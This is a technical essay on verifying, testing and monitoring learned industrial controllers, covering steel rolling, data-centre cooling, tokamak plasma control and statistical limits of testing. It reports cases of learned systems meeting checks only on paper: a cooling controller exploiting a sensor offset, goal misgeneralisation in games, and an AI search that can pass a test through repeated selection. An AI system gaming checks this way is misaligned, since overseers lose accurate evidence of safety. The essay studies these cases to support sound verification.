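The list of limits can also be incomplete, even when each limit is correct and correctly enforced. The steel-rolling study is an example. A hot slab passes repeatedly through the mill, and before each pass the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to turn the rolls. A job might reduce a slab from 100 mm to 10 mm in at most 25 passes.

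Siboni and colleagues ran their language-model search 52 times, for 730 rounds in all. Half the runs found their best controller by the fourth round, but only one found the best controller overall. The researchers then audited 174 controllers, 18 from that run and 156 from a separate series of 15 shorter searches, which restarted from scratch on a fixed schedule.

The audit starts with static analysis, which checks for faults such as forbidden operations or possible division by zero, and calculates the range of commands the code could produce. The solver Z3 then tries to prove requirements for every input within stated ranges. For requirements that Z3 can't handle, the audit runs tests on 207 inputs, including seven chosen as difficult cases. The audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

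Z3 proved that all 174 controllers meet three safety requirements. The controllers never command a reduction that would make the slab thinner than its target, exceed the mill's limit for one pass, or be negative. This result is partly due to the mask, a list of permitted commands that the simulator provides before each pass and enforces. The proofs show that any reduction on the list meets the three requirements. They therefore resemble a proof about a shield, since a very different controller that chose from the same list would also meet the requirements.

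The proofs don't cover everything a mill operator would call safety. They apply only to programs that finish normally, so the tests have to catch crashes. The requirements also cover the commands but not the resulting force and torque, so the best controller could pass the audit and still exceed the force and torque limits 13 times.

The audit software also had faults. Incorrect masks made 22 controllers appear to break requirements that they met. More worrying for a reviewer, Z3's translator kept using old values when it couldn't translate code, which led to false proofs for 63 controllers that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The best controller was one of them. With a target of 5 mm, it outputs a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab. The 207 test inputs didn't reveal this either. Another requirement compared a formula with itself, so every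 controller passed. After Siboni and colleagues corrected the requirement, Z3 could prove it for 98 controllers.

The researchers also tried the controllers on 42 jobs outside the usual range. The best controller failed to finish five of them, while the hand-written one failed to finish two. In one job, the best controller had to roll a 100 mm slab down to 2 mm. It got to 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove. A rule for removing the rest in a single pass didn't apply because the mask allowed at most 3.4 mm, which was 15 nanometres too little. Another rule then set the reduction to 0.5 mm. The simulated mill ignores reductions of less than 1 mm, so the slab's thickness didn't change and the controller repeated the same setting until the job ran out of passes.

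Neither the reward during the search nor the safety requirements revealed this stall. The 2 mm target was also outside the 5 to 15 mm range that the proofs covered, but extending the range wouldn't have exposed the stall, because a controller that requests too little never breaks any of the three requirements. The 0.7 mm request for the 7.05 mm slab lies within the range, and the mill wouldn't respond to it either.

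Siboni and colleagues suggest simulating each new job with about four different controllers and using the one that does best. Four controllers from the same search failed on only one of the 42 jobs, and a group from the restarted searches finished all of them. This approach makes a stall less likely, but it depends on the stall showing up in simulation before the real job starts.

### Safety properties and progress properties

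Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which forbid something, from progress properties, which require something to happen eventually. If a run violates a safety property, such as "the slab never gets thinner than its target", there is a moment after which nothing can repair the violation. No finite log can prove that a run violates a progress property, such as "the slab eventually reaches its target", because the controller could in principle still finish, however long it has stalled.

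A stalled controller can pass every safety check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows that, for software agents, blocking an action never violates a safety property that the agent has respected so far. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) cites Schneider's earlier result that a monitor which can only stop a program can enforce all safety properties and no others. In a physical system, blocking a command may still violate a safety property, because a vehicle, for example, keeps moving after the filter blocks its next command.

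Engineers can make a progress property easier to check by adding a deadline. "The slab reaches its target within 25 passes" is a safety property in the technical sense, since engineers can detect a violation from a log of 25 passes. However, a filter can't enforce a deadline by blocking commands, because blocking a pass doesn't bring the slab closer to its target. Developers have to show before deployment that the policy meets the deadline, or provide a backup that can finish the job.

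Siboni and colleagues give a one-line requirement that would have caught the stall: if at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass, the controller must request at least 1 mm. Z3 could check this in the same way as the three safety requirements. The requirement rules out endless repetition of the same useless request but still allows slow progress, since the 98 mm in the example would take 98 passes at 1 mm each. A stricter rule could require each pass to remove at least the remaining thickness divided by the number of passes left.

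### Looking for missing requirements

A reviewer can test a list of requirements by checking whether a controller that does nothing would satisfy them. A steel-rolling controller that always commands a reduction of zero satisfies all three proved requirements, so they can't guarantee that the steel gets thinner. The reviewer should then name a quantity that has to keep falling until the job is done, such as the remaining thickness, and ask for a requirement that makes it fall. Software can also search for states in which the controller's command changes nothing, since a controller without memory or randomness will repeat that command until something outside the controller changes.

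Reviewers can also list the kinds of damage the operator fears and check that a requirement addresses the cause of each. If too much torque can break the mill, there should be a requirement about torque, not just a limit on thickness removed per pass. This check would have pointed to the 13 violations before anyone ran a simulation.

Experts usually find it easier to recognise a bad run than to list every requirement in advance. Luo and colleagues saw this with the managers of their two sites, who could readily say whether a situation broke a rule but had never had to write all the rules down precisely. A reviewer can therefore have a critic search for runs that satisfy every written requirement and show them to the plant's operators. Each run that the operators reject points to a missing requirement. The search can't prove that the list is complete, and it can find a bad run only if the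 simulator can produce it.

### Operator-set limits in data-centre cooling

Google's data centres provide an early example of a learned controller working within reviewed limits. From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018, Google let a system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict the effect of possible commands. The system discarded commands it had low confidence in and checked the best ones against limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checked them against its own limits.

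If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rule-based control at any time. The designers also kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. Gamble and Gao reported average savings of about 30%, while MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported around 40% for the earlier recommendation system. Gamble and Gao don't report how often either check rejected a command, so outsiders can't tell how much the system's safety depended on the checks.

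*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that critics faulted the 40% claim for its lack of peer review. Google's 17.9% cost reduction from model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the plant, is better documented. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source confirms this. The uncertainty matters for claims about performance, but much less for the limits, which apply to commands from any source.

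Luo and colleagues describe such limits in much more detail. They tested a learned controller on a university campus and in a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. For three months it alternated with the old rules, usually daily. It used 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and sensor readings stayed within their limits about as often as under the old rules.

Writing the limits was a large part of the work. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted command, so it handed control back to the old rules. Other limits were so tight that both controllers violated them. The team also compared the two controllers' decisions and found useful commands that the old rules gave but the new limits prohibited. Trane, which supplied the building controls, helped relax these limits. A reviewer who looked only for dangerous gaps in the list of limits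 would have missed all of these faults.

The limits also applied to sensor readings, not true temperatures. In one case, the water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). The sensors in the chillers read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe, and the controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F so that the pipe sensor would read 45°F. This met the limit if the pipe sensor was accurate, but if it had been reading 2°F too low, the water would have been too warm and the log would have shown no violation.

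Learned cooling controllers have since spread, although much of the evidence comes from their developers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre from a controller trained on past records. In a press release, the cooling-software company Phaidra (2026) claims its learned controllers reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control, including in tests at the cloud provider CoreWeave. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that published savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect.

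Operators have become more sceptical of AI. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, cite surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions in data centres fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute much of the decline to worries about new points of failure and decisions that nobody can explain. Their system first tests each candidate policy on a digital twin, a simulation updated with measurements from the plant, and experts check the results. In a real data centre, the system saved up to 4.09% of energy while staying within the agreed service limits.

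## What can training environments and simulated tests establish?

Simulated tests can show how a policy behaves under the physics and conditions in the simulator, but not how often those conditions will occur on the real plant or what the policy will do in conditions that nobody simulated. A learned policy often trains in the same simulator that later tests it, so a mistake in the simulator can cause a fault in the policy that the tests then miss.

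### A plasma controller trained in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough to conduct electricity. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to control the 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network reads magnetic and current sensors and sets new coil voltages 10,000 times a second. Training ran on 5,000 copies of a simulator at once and usually took one to three days.

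The team then ran the network on the real machine without adjusting it further. In one test lasting about a second, the typical error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 cm, within the team's target of 2 cm.

The simulator left out how heat moves through the plasma and changes its pressure. Degrave and colleagues instead used domain randomisation, starting each training run with random values for the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. The values stayed fixed during the run and the controller could not see them, so it had to learn commands that worked across those ranges. The researchers credit this variation with helping the controller cope when they heated the plasma from outside, a process the simulator did not model.

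*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up on the same machine, addressed accuracy, lasting errors and training time. According to *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), researchers have since demonstrated learned magnetic control on four other tokamaks: DIII-D, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U. Their reports are a good source of information about defects in training environments, because the teams could compare each simulator with a real plasma.

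### Inspecting the environment

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) lists four things that can differ between a simulator and reality: the policy's actions, its observations, the plant's next state and the reward. A reviewer can check each against measurements. The reviewer also needs to check the range of conditions, the rules that end a training run and whether the simulator has bugs.

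In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues first trained controllers in a simulator without external heating. The simulated plasma cooled during every run, so the controllers trained mostly at low pressure. In a real test with more heating than in the reference experiment, the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. For later controllers, the team held the temperature and density profiles constant within each simulated run and scaled them by a random factor of up to 4. These controllers' errors did not grow with pressure in the conditions tested.

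**Sensors.** In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared their simulator with two real experiments. To match the measured behaviour, they had to multiply the simulated position reading by 2.6 for one experiment and 2.3 for the other, and add realistic noise. Without these corrections, the simulated plasma in the second experiment tended to escape control, although the same conventional controller had held the real one. A controller that receives a reading less than half its proper size reacts less than half as strongly as it should.

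When the current in a coil of the TCV tokamak changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage, the power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for a while. The simulator modeled the supplies only as a delay and a voltage offset, so a policy would not have encountered this fault in training. Degrave and colleagues changed the reward to discourage currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply a higher voltage when the current crossed zero.

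**Range of conditions.** Xing and colleagues trained their policy on a model reconstructed from a single experiment. On the real machine, the policy held the plasma well for 100 milliseconds while the plasma current was nearly constant. When the current ramped down, the plasma drifted and its oscillations grew. They attribute this to a mismatch between the model and the machine.

**Episode endings.** In the same study, a training run ends if the plasma moves 5 cm from its target, and the reward at each step is the reduction in position error. Ignoring discounting, the rewards sum to the starting error minus the final error. A run that starts 1 cm off scores −4 if it loses the plasma at 5 cm, and −3.9 if it keeps the plasma 4.9 cm off until time runs out. The published reward therefore penalizes losing the plasma barely more than controlling it badly, even though a real loss of vertical control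 can threaten the machine's structure. The trained policy held the plasma anyway, but a reviewer should question a rule like this. Degrave and colleagues gave a large negative reward when a run ended in failure. They also ended runs that entered regions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, so that the policy learned to avoid them.

In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm from thousands of starting positions, many with the gripper already touching an object. They warn that invalid starting positions can produce physically impossible behaviour, so they checked each one for collisions and ran the simulator for a few steps before accepting it. For instance, if a peg starts out overlapping the wall of its hole, a simulator may push the two apart with enormous force, and a policy could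 learn to rely on that push.

Running the policy in a second simulator can expose such tricks, because the second is unlikely to have the same bug. However, *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes how robotics teams have to keep using one simulator because supporting another takes too much engineering work. A reviewer should ask whether the final tests used different software from the training.

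### What domain randomisation optimises

A simulator can be inaccurate from the start, or become inaccurate as the real plant drifts. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) lists temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling as causes of drift in particle accelerators. Domain randomisation can allow for both problems if the range of simulated plants is wide enough to include the real one.

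Let $\theta$ stand for the physical properties drawn at the start of a run, and $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ on that plant. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\,[J_\theta(\pi)],$$

where $p$ is the distribution the designers chose. This is an average, so a policy can do very badly on rare plants and still win. Suppose 5% of simulated floors are slippery. Policy A scores 100 on a dry floor and 0 on a slippery one, while policy B scores 95 and 90. A averages 95 and B averages 94.75, so training prefers the policy that fails on every slippery floor. A reviewer should therefore ask for the result on each condition separately. The ControlHarbor grader works this way, since a controller must pass on every altered plant in its task.

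*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that more randomisation made a racing policy more robust but also more cautious, which limited its performance.

According to Subbotin and colleagues, a clearly stated range shows the operator where to expect known performance. A future power plant could also treat any state outside that range as a failure and activate its protection systems. This requires sensors that can detect when the plant has left the range, but measurements of plasma temperature and pressure, which the team varied in training, are rarely available in real time.

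### Equal scores, different controllers

Even a sound environment may not determine which controller training will produce. In the one-line motor controller from earlier sections, each step multiplies the error by $1.5 - bK$, where $b$ is the motor's strength and $K$ is the gain. Suppose the simulator always sets $b$ to 1 and the score depends only on the size of the error.

| Gain $K$ | Simulated motor ($b = 1$) | Weak motor ($b = 0.5$) | Strong motor ($b = 1.2$) |
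|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.05, error grows | 0.42 |
| 2.1 | −0.6 | 0.45 | −1.02, error grows |

Both gains reduce the error by 40% per step in the simulator, so training there doesn't favor either. But one fails with a weak motor and the other with a strong one.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) named this problem. A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper showed that such models can behave very differently in use, with examples from image recognition, medicine, language and genomics.

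Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, studied a similar problem on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained a walking policy twice with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). After the reward levelled off, they took 13 versions of the policy and ranked them by how well the real robot stepped in place. They then tested whether simulation could have predicted the ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

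Reward during training was negatively correlated with real performance. Scores from a second simulator, set up to match the real test, had a correlation with real performance below 0.25, as did scores from a version in which a trained attacker pushed the robot. A developer who picked the controller with the best simulated score would have done little better than picking at random.

Five other versions walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. Simulation ranked them perfectly by one reward function, but for another, which counted only torso stability, its results had a correlation of −0.3 with reality. Five versions are too few to distinguish −0.3 from no correlation. The results do show that a simulator can predict one measure of performance well and another poorly.

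Khor and Weng propose ranking policies by a pessimistic estimate, which gives more weight to the bad outcomes seen in simulation. This raised the correlation for the 13 versions to 0.55 at the best setting, but finding that setting required the real results. They also offer a proof that the pessimistic ranking is never less reliable than the ordinary one. One step of the proof is the claim that the reweighting can't increase the variance of the outcomes, which isn't true in general. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time and the reweighting lowers this to 70%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

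Random seeds can matter as much as design choices. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained robot-arm policies on recorded demonstrations and tested them on a real arm. Four copies of the pretrained model SmolVLA, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of 10. The seed changed only the order of the training examples and the random noise. The copies differed mainly in whether the arm started moving. With another method, ACT, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance would explain.

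Yin and colleagues also saw different seeds produce different strategies. One policy dropped a peg and grasped it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to fail on the real robot. A reviewer therefore has to approve one particular set of weights, tested as it will run, and not just the training recipe.

### Learning the wrong goal

A policy can also act competently in new conditions but pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from capability misgeneralisation, in which the policy acts incompetently outside its training conditions.

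*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the original experiments. In the best-known one, an agent learned a platform game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still jump over obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. In training, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

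A hypothetical electric water heater is trained to buy power when it is cheap, and in all the training data the cheap hours are between 1 and 5 in the morning. Its policy receives both the price and the time, and it may learn to follow the clock, which scores just as well. If it does, the heater will still run at night after the tariff changes and noon becomes the cheapest time. The water is hot and the heater stays within every safety limit, so nobody may notice until the bill arrives. A reviewer could have found the ambiguity by looking for two measurements that always moved together in training.

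*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that more varied training may reduce the problem by separating the two goals. Randomisation can still be too weak. If only one training run in 1,000 has an unusual tariff, a policy that follows the clock loses at most 0.1% of the achievable reward on average, provided every run counts equally. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows mathematically that training on the average can leave such errors in place, and it finds them in grid-world experiments with domain randomisation. It proposes minimising regret in the worst environment instead, which gives a rare tariff as much weight as a common one. Methods of this kind did better in the experiments but didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

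Reading the policy can also help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a chain of simple tests. The agent had to reach a goal in a grid while avoiding lava, both of which were always in the same places. The researchers could tell from the tree that the agent would have trouble if the goal or the lava moved. Tests confirmed that it got stuck, and training with random positions fixed the problem. The study calls this goal misgeneralisation, although an agent that gets stuck isn't pursuing any goal competently.

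All these experiments took place in games or grids, so they don't show how often this happens in industrial controllers. The distinction between incompetence and pursuing the wrong goal still matters when engineers try to repair a controller. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, giving a policy a better model of its surroundings would probably reduce incompetent behaviour but could make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

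### Choosing the next environment to test

A designer can test only a small part of the possible environments, so it matters which come first. The authors of *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan, let a program choose them. It treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, as in the work on combining rewards from separate rooms, and keeps a list of weights $w$ that would fit the evidence so far. It then picks the environment $M$ with the largest expected information gain,

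$$I(w; M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\,[H(w \mid \text{the designer's answer in } M)],$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about $w$. If every weighting on the list leads to the same path in some environment, the designer's answer there teaches the program nothing. If half of them make the car overtake and half make it wait, the answer can rule out half the list.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* tested this with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own university. In a simplified driving simulator, a car had to merge into the leftmost lane among traffic cones and other vehicles. The experts wrote reward functions over four rounds. Between rounds, they received a new environment chosen at random, for how informative it was, or for its difficulty, measured by how close the car was to obstacles and other vehicles.

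The researchers then counted violations in environments that the experts hadn't seen, using seven criteria such as collisions and leaving the road. The reward functions designed with the most informative environments caused the fewest violations on average. Judging by the experts' ratings of the car's behaviour, these environments also exposed more failures than the difficult ones.

The program often found failures without searching for them directly, because a reward function tends to fail where its meaning is still ambiguous. Some of these failures, such as a car narrowly missing another, broke none of the seven criteria. A search for collisions would not have found them, but an expert watching the car could see that something was wrong.

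The method checks the reward function and assumes the simulator is right. It also works best if the development environments include everything the car will meet in use. The other vehicles drove at constant speed, which real drivers don't do. The program also has to plan a path for every combination of candidate weights and candidate environment, which is feasible for a simple car but not for a policy that takes a day to train.

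### What a series of clean tests proves

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the tester draws $n$ runs independently. The chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean series would be a remarkable stroke of luck, so the tester rules out every $p$ for which this chance is below some small number $\delta$. The largest value left satisfies $(1-p)^n = \delta$, which gives the bound that the ControlHarbor grader uses,

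$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

with confidence $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the bound is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is large.

| Clean runs | Failure probability is at most (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.072 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 |

If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs instead of 3 million to show a failure rate below one in a million.

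Tests of learned controllers on real machines are usually much smaller. Xing and colleagues report stable control in more than ten experiments. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, even if the experiments were a random sample of the machine's operation.

The bound also assumes that the tester chose the controller before seeing the results. A controller that fails in 10% of runs has a 1.5% chance of passing 40 runs in a row. If an AI system tries 50 such controllers on the same test, the chance that at least one passes is more than half. The developers need a fresh set of runs to test the controller that passes, and they shouldn't use those runs to choose again.

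Above all, the bound applies only to the distribution that the runs came from. Suppose a robot always falls on an icy floor, and one simulated floor in 1,000 is icy. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs will include no ice, in which case the tester would correctly conclude that the failure rate in the simulator is below 0.3%. In a loading bay where the floor is icy one day in five, the robot will fall on each of those days. More runs would eventually have revealed the fall, but they could not show how often the loading bay freezes. If the simulator had no icy floors, even 3 million clean runs would provide no evidence about ice.

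Real trials can correct some of this error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes running the same policy from the same starting condition on the robot and in simulation. The average difference between the paired results can correct the average of a much larger set of simulated runs. For example, if the policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs, but its success rate in the paired trials is 18 percentage points lower on the robot than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 72%. Simulation saves many real trials if the real and simulated runs in each pair tend to succeed or fail together, but very few if they don't. The correction applies only to conditions like those in the real trials.

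### Searching for rare failures

Testers can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Khor and Weng describe the standard method, importance sampling. The tester draws conditions from a distribution $q$ that contains more trouble than the expected one, $p$, and then weights each result to correct for this:

$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}.$$

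Suppose a floor is icy in one run out of 10,000, and a robot falls on half of the icy floors and never on dry ones. In ordinary testing, the robot would fall about once in 20,000 runs. If the tester makes the floor icy in half of 1,000 runs, the robot falls about 250 times. The tester then weights each fall by the normal frequency of ice divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated fall rate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000, which is the correct one in 20,000.

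The tester has to know how often the floor is icy. If the tester assumes one in 10,000 and the true figure is one in 100, the estimate is 100 times too low. The tester also has to include every condition that causes failures. If every test began with a full battery, a robot that also falls when its battery is nearly empty would look safer than it is. The simulator must also get the physics of ice right, which is difficult because engineers usually have the fewest measurements of rare conditions.

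Other searches look for a failure without estimating its probability. An optimiser might vary the floor, the load and the timing of a push to bring the robot as close to falling as possible. A critic in a debate could use such a search to look for counterexamples. If the search finds nothing, the reviewer learns only that this search found no failure, and the bound for clean runs doesn't apply because the runs weren't a random sample. Another limitation appeared in Khor and Weng's study, where the policies that best withstood the attacker's pushes were not reliably the best on the real robot.

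### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

For the most dangerous systems, even a million runs is far too few. In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA considered aircraft software, for which a common target was at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or 340,000 years on one machine.

Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument in the same year. Suppose a system has run for $t$ hours without failing, and before the test every failure rate $\lambda$ seemed equally plausible. After the test, the probability density of $\lambda$ is $t e^{-\lambda t}$, so the chance of another $t$ hours without a failure is

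$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A year of operation without failure justifies only even odds that the next year will also be free of failures. To be confident about a much longer period, an engineer needs strong, defensible reasons from before the test to expect the system to be reliable, such as a proof or a very simple design.

With 5,000 simulators, each running 100 times faster than the plant, simulating 3 billion hours of operation would take 250 days. The result would describe the simulator. To apply it to the plant, someone would have to show that the conditions causing a failure once in a billion hours occur about as often in the simulator as in reality, and nobody has a billion hours of records from one furnace or one type of robot to compare against.

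Redundancy can lower the number of tests needed, but only if the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose a vessel's controller fails in at most one batch in 1,000, and a thermal fuse fails at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. A few thousand tests of each could support these figures. If the fuse is no more likely to fail when the controller does, the liquid will overheat in at most one batch in a million. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence for two pieces of software takes about as many tests as testers were trying to avoid, since separate programming teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A fuse shares no code, sensor or power supply with the controller, so engineers have physical reasons to expect independent failures, but they still need to check that the heat from a controller fault can't damage the fuse before it acts.

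## When does a design approval stop applying to the running controller?

A design approval stops applying as soon as one of its assumptions about the controller or the plant is false, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A vehicle with worn brakes drives normally until it has to stop quickly, so an operator who waits for bad results may learn about the wear from an accident. It is safer to check directly whether the assumptions still hold.

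### What can change after the review

| Change | Assumption it breaks | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation and timing | The installed program gives the same commands as the reviewed code, on schedule | Feed both the same recorded measurements and compare the commands; log the longest delay |
| Changed settings | Limits, gains and takeover thresholds have their approved values | Compare the settings with the approved copy at every start |
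| Worn actuator | A command has the expected effect | Send a known command and measure the response |
| Drifting sensor | The reading is accurate to within the stated error | Compare it with a freshly calibrated instrument |
| Modified plant | The plant still matches its model | Repeat the experiments behind the model |
| Another controller on the plant | Disturbances stay within the reviewed range | Log the other controller's commands and test both together |
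| Retraining | The running policy is the one that passed the tests | Compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with the approved one |
| Online learning | The policy still behaves as it did during review | Run the current and approved policies on a fixed set of states and compare the commands |

Compiling a controller can change its behaviour even when nobody changes the design. A compiler translates the reviewed code into machine instructions, and developers often store a network's weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster. Either step can alter the rounding. One of the steel-rolling controllers stalled because a thickness was 15 nanometres over a limit, so a tiny rounding difference can decide which rule a program follows.

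Wear can take a machine outside the range of a proof with almost no visible effect. The one-line motor controller with a gain of 0.6 provably works for any motor strength $b$ between 5/6 and 25/6. Software can estimate the strength from each step:

$$b = \frac{x_{t+1}-1.5\,x_t}{u_t}.$$

If the error is 10, the command is −6 and the next error is 10.2, then $b$ is 0.8 and the proof no longer applies, even though the error has grown by only 2%.

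Sensor drift is harder to detect because the other checks rely on the sensors. Two sensors of the same age in the same hot pipe may drift together, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

A maintenance team might fit a stronger heater, or a contractor might add a controller for the liquid level. Neither change alters the approved code, so comparing files would miss both. The people who authorise work on the plant therefore need the list of assumptions as much as the software team does.

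### Monitoring the assumptions

Software can make some of these measurements continuously. It predicts how the plant should respond to each command, measures the actual response, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. Unlike action-level oversight, it doesn't check whether the command was sensible, so a foolish command raises no alarm if the plant responds as predicted.

For example, the repaired controller for the heated vessel in the section on debate switches the heater off when the weighted average of the liquid and block temperatures reaches 89 °C, which is safe only if the vessel is full.

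A 10 kW heater adds 100 kJ in ten seconds, and the full vessel stores 100 kJ per kelvin, so the average $\bar T$ should rise by 1 K. After every ten seconds of heating, the monitor calculates the prediction error

$$r = \Delta \bar T_{\text{measured}} - 1\text{ K}$$

and raises an alarm if $r$ is larger than a threshold $h$ in either direction. Suppose sensor noise gives $r$ a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 K when the model is right. In a half-full vessel, $r$ is small at first, because the block warms before the liquid does, and then climbs towards 0.9 K.

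| Threshold $h$ | False alarms | Time until the error in a half-full vessel exceeds $h$, ignoring noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 K | One per hour of heating | 30 s |
| 0.4 K | One per 44 hours | 40 s |
| 0.5 K | One per 4,800 hours | 50 s |

The lowest threshold saves 20 seconds, but operators would soon ignore or disable an alarm that sounds every hour. At 0.5 K, false alarms are rare. The fallback is to switch the heater off and keep it off until someone inspects the vessel. If the batch started at 20 °C, the liquid and the block settle at about 30 °C, far below the 90 °C limit. Real sensor noise often has more extreme values than a normal distribution, so engineers should check the false-alarm rate against records from a healthy plant.

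This threshold misses slower changes. An increase in the block's heat capacity from 5 to 7 kJ per kelvin is enough to break the 90 °C limit, but the prediction error peaks at only 0.27 K, in the first ten seconds after a cold start. Averaging that error over 25 cold starts reduces the noise to 0.02 K, which makes the shift obvious. The vessel therefore needs a quick test for sudden changes and a slow one for drift.

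How much the monitor can detect also depends on what the plant is doing. When the heater is off and everything is at the same temperature, a half-full vessel gives the same readings as a full one. Operators may therefore have to schedule a test.

### When the alarm comes too late

An alarm helps only if it sounds while the fallback can still prevent harm. Suppose someone half-fills the vessel with liquid at 80 °C while the block is still at 200 °C. The controller calculates an average of 86 °C and leaves the heater on. The true average is 91.4 °C, so the liquid will pass 90 °C even if the fallback cuts the power immediately, whatever the alarm threshold.

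Engineers could check the liquid level before the heater starts, or they could leave a larger safety margin. If the rules forbid a start with the block above 150 °C, the true average temperature in the same half-full vessel is at most 86.7 °C. The prediction error is then about 0.7 K, and the monitor will usually raise the alarm at its first check. Including the 2-second switching delay, the liquid peaks at about 89 °C. If the monitor misses the error at the first check because of noise, another ten seconds of heating adds 1.9 K, and the liquid exceeds the limit.

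A stronger fallback, such as a valve that lets in cold water, would allow a later alarm. If nothing can act in time, engineers have to limit the damage in other ways, such as keeping people away from the vessel. A late alarm still helps the owners of other vessels with the same design, who can stop theirs.

### Policies that keep learning

Learning after deployment is the hardest case because the policy changes in response to data that didn't exist during the review. The vessel's monitor wouldn't reveal this change, since the plant would still respond to each command as predicted. Learning can also hide wear, because the policy may learn to send larger commands as a motor weakens, and the machine then performs well until the motor reaches its limit.

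The simplest solution is to freeze the policy. Reviewers approve it once, and software checks that the weights haven't changed. But a frozen policy performs worse when the motor changes, because it can't adapt. With the one-line motor controller and a gain of 0.9, each step leaves 60% of the error on a normal motor but 78% on a motor at 80% strength. A learning controller could raise the gain to 1.9 and remove almost all of the weaker motor's error in one step. Freezing the policy also doesn't stop the motor from weakening further, and at half strength the error would grow with each step.

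Reviewers can instead approve a range of updates in advance. Suppose they allow any gain $K$ between 0.7 and 2.0 for motor strengths $b$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Each step multiplies the error by $1.5 - bK$, which always lies between −0.9 and 0.94. The error therefore shrinks by at least 6% per step, whichever permitted gain the controller learns and however often the gain changes.

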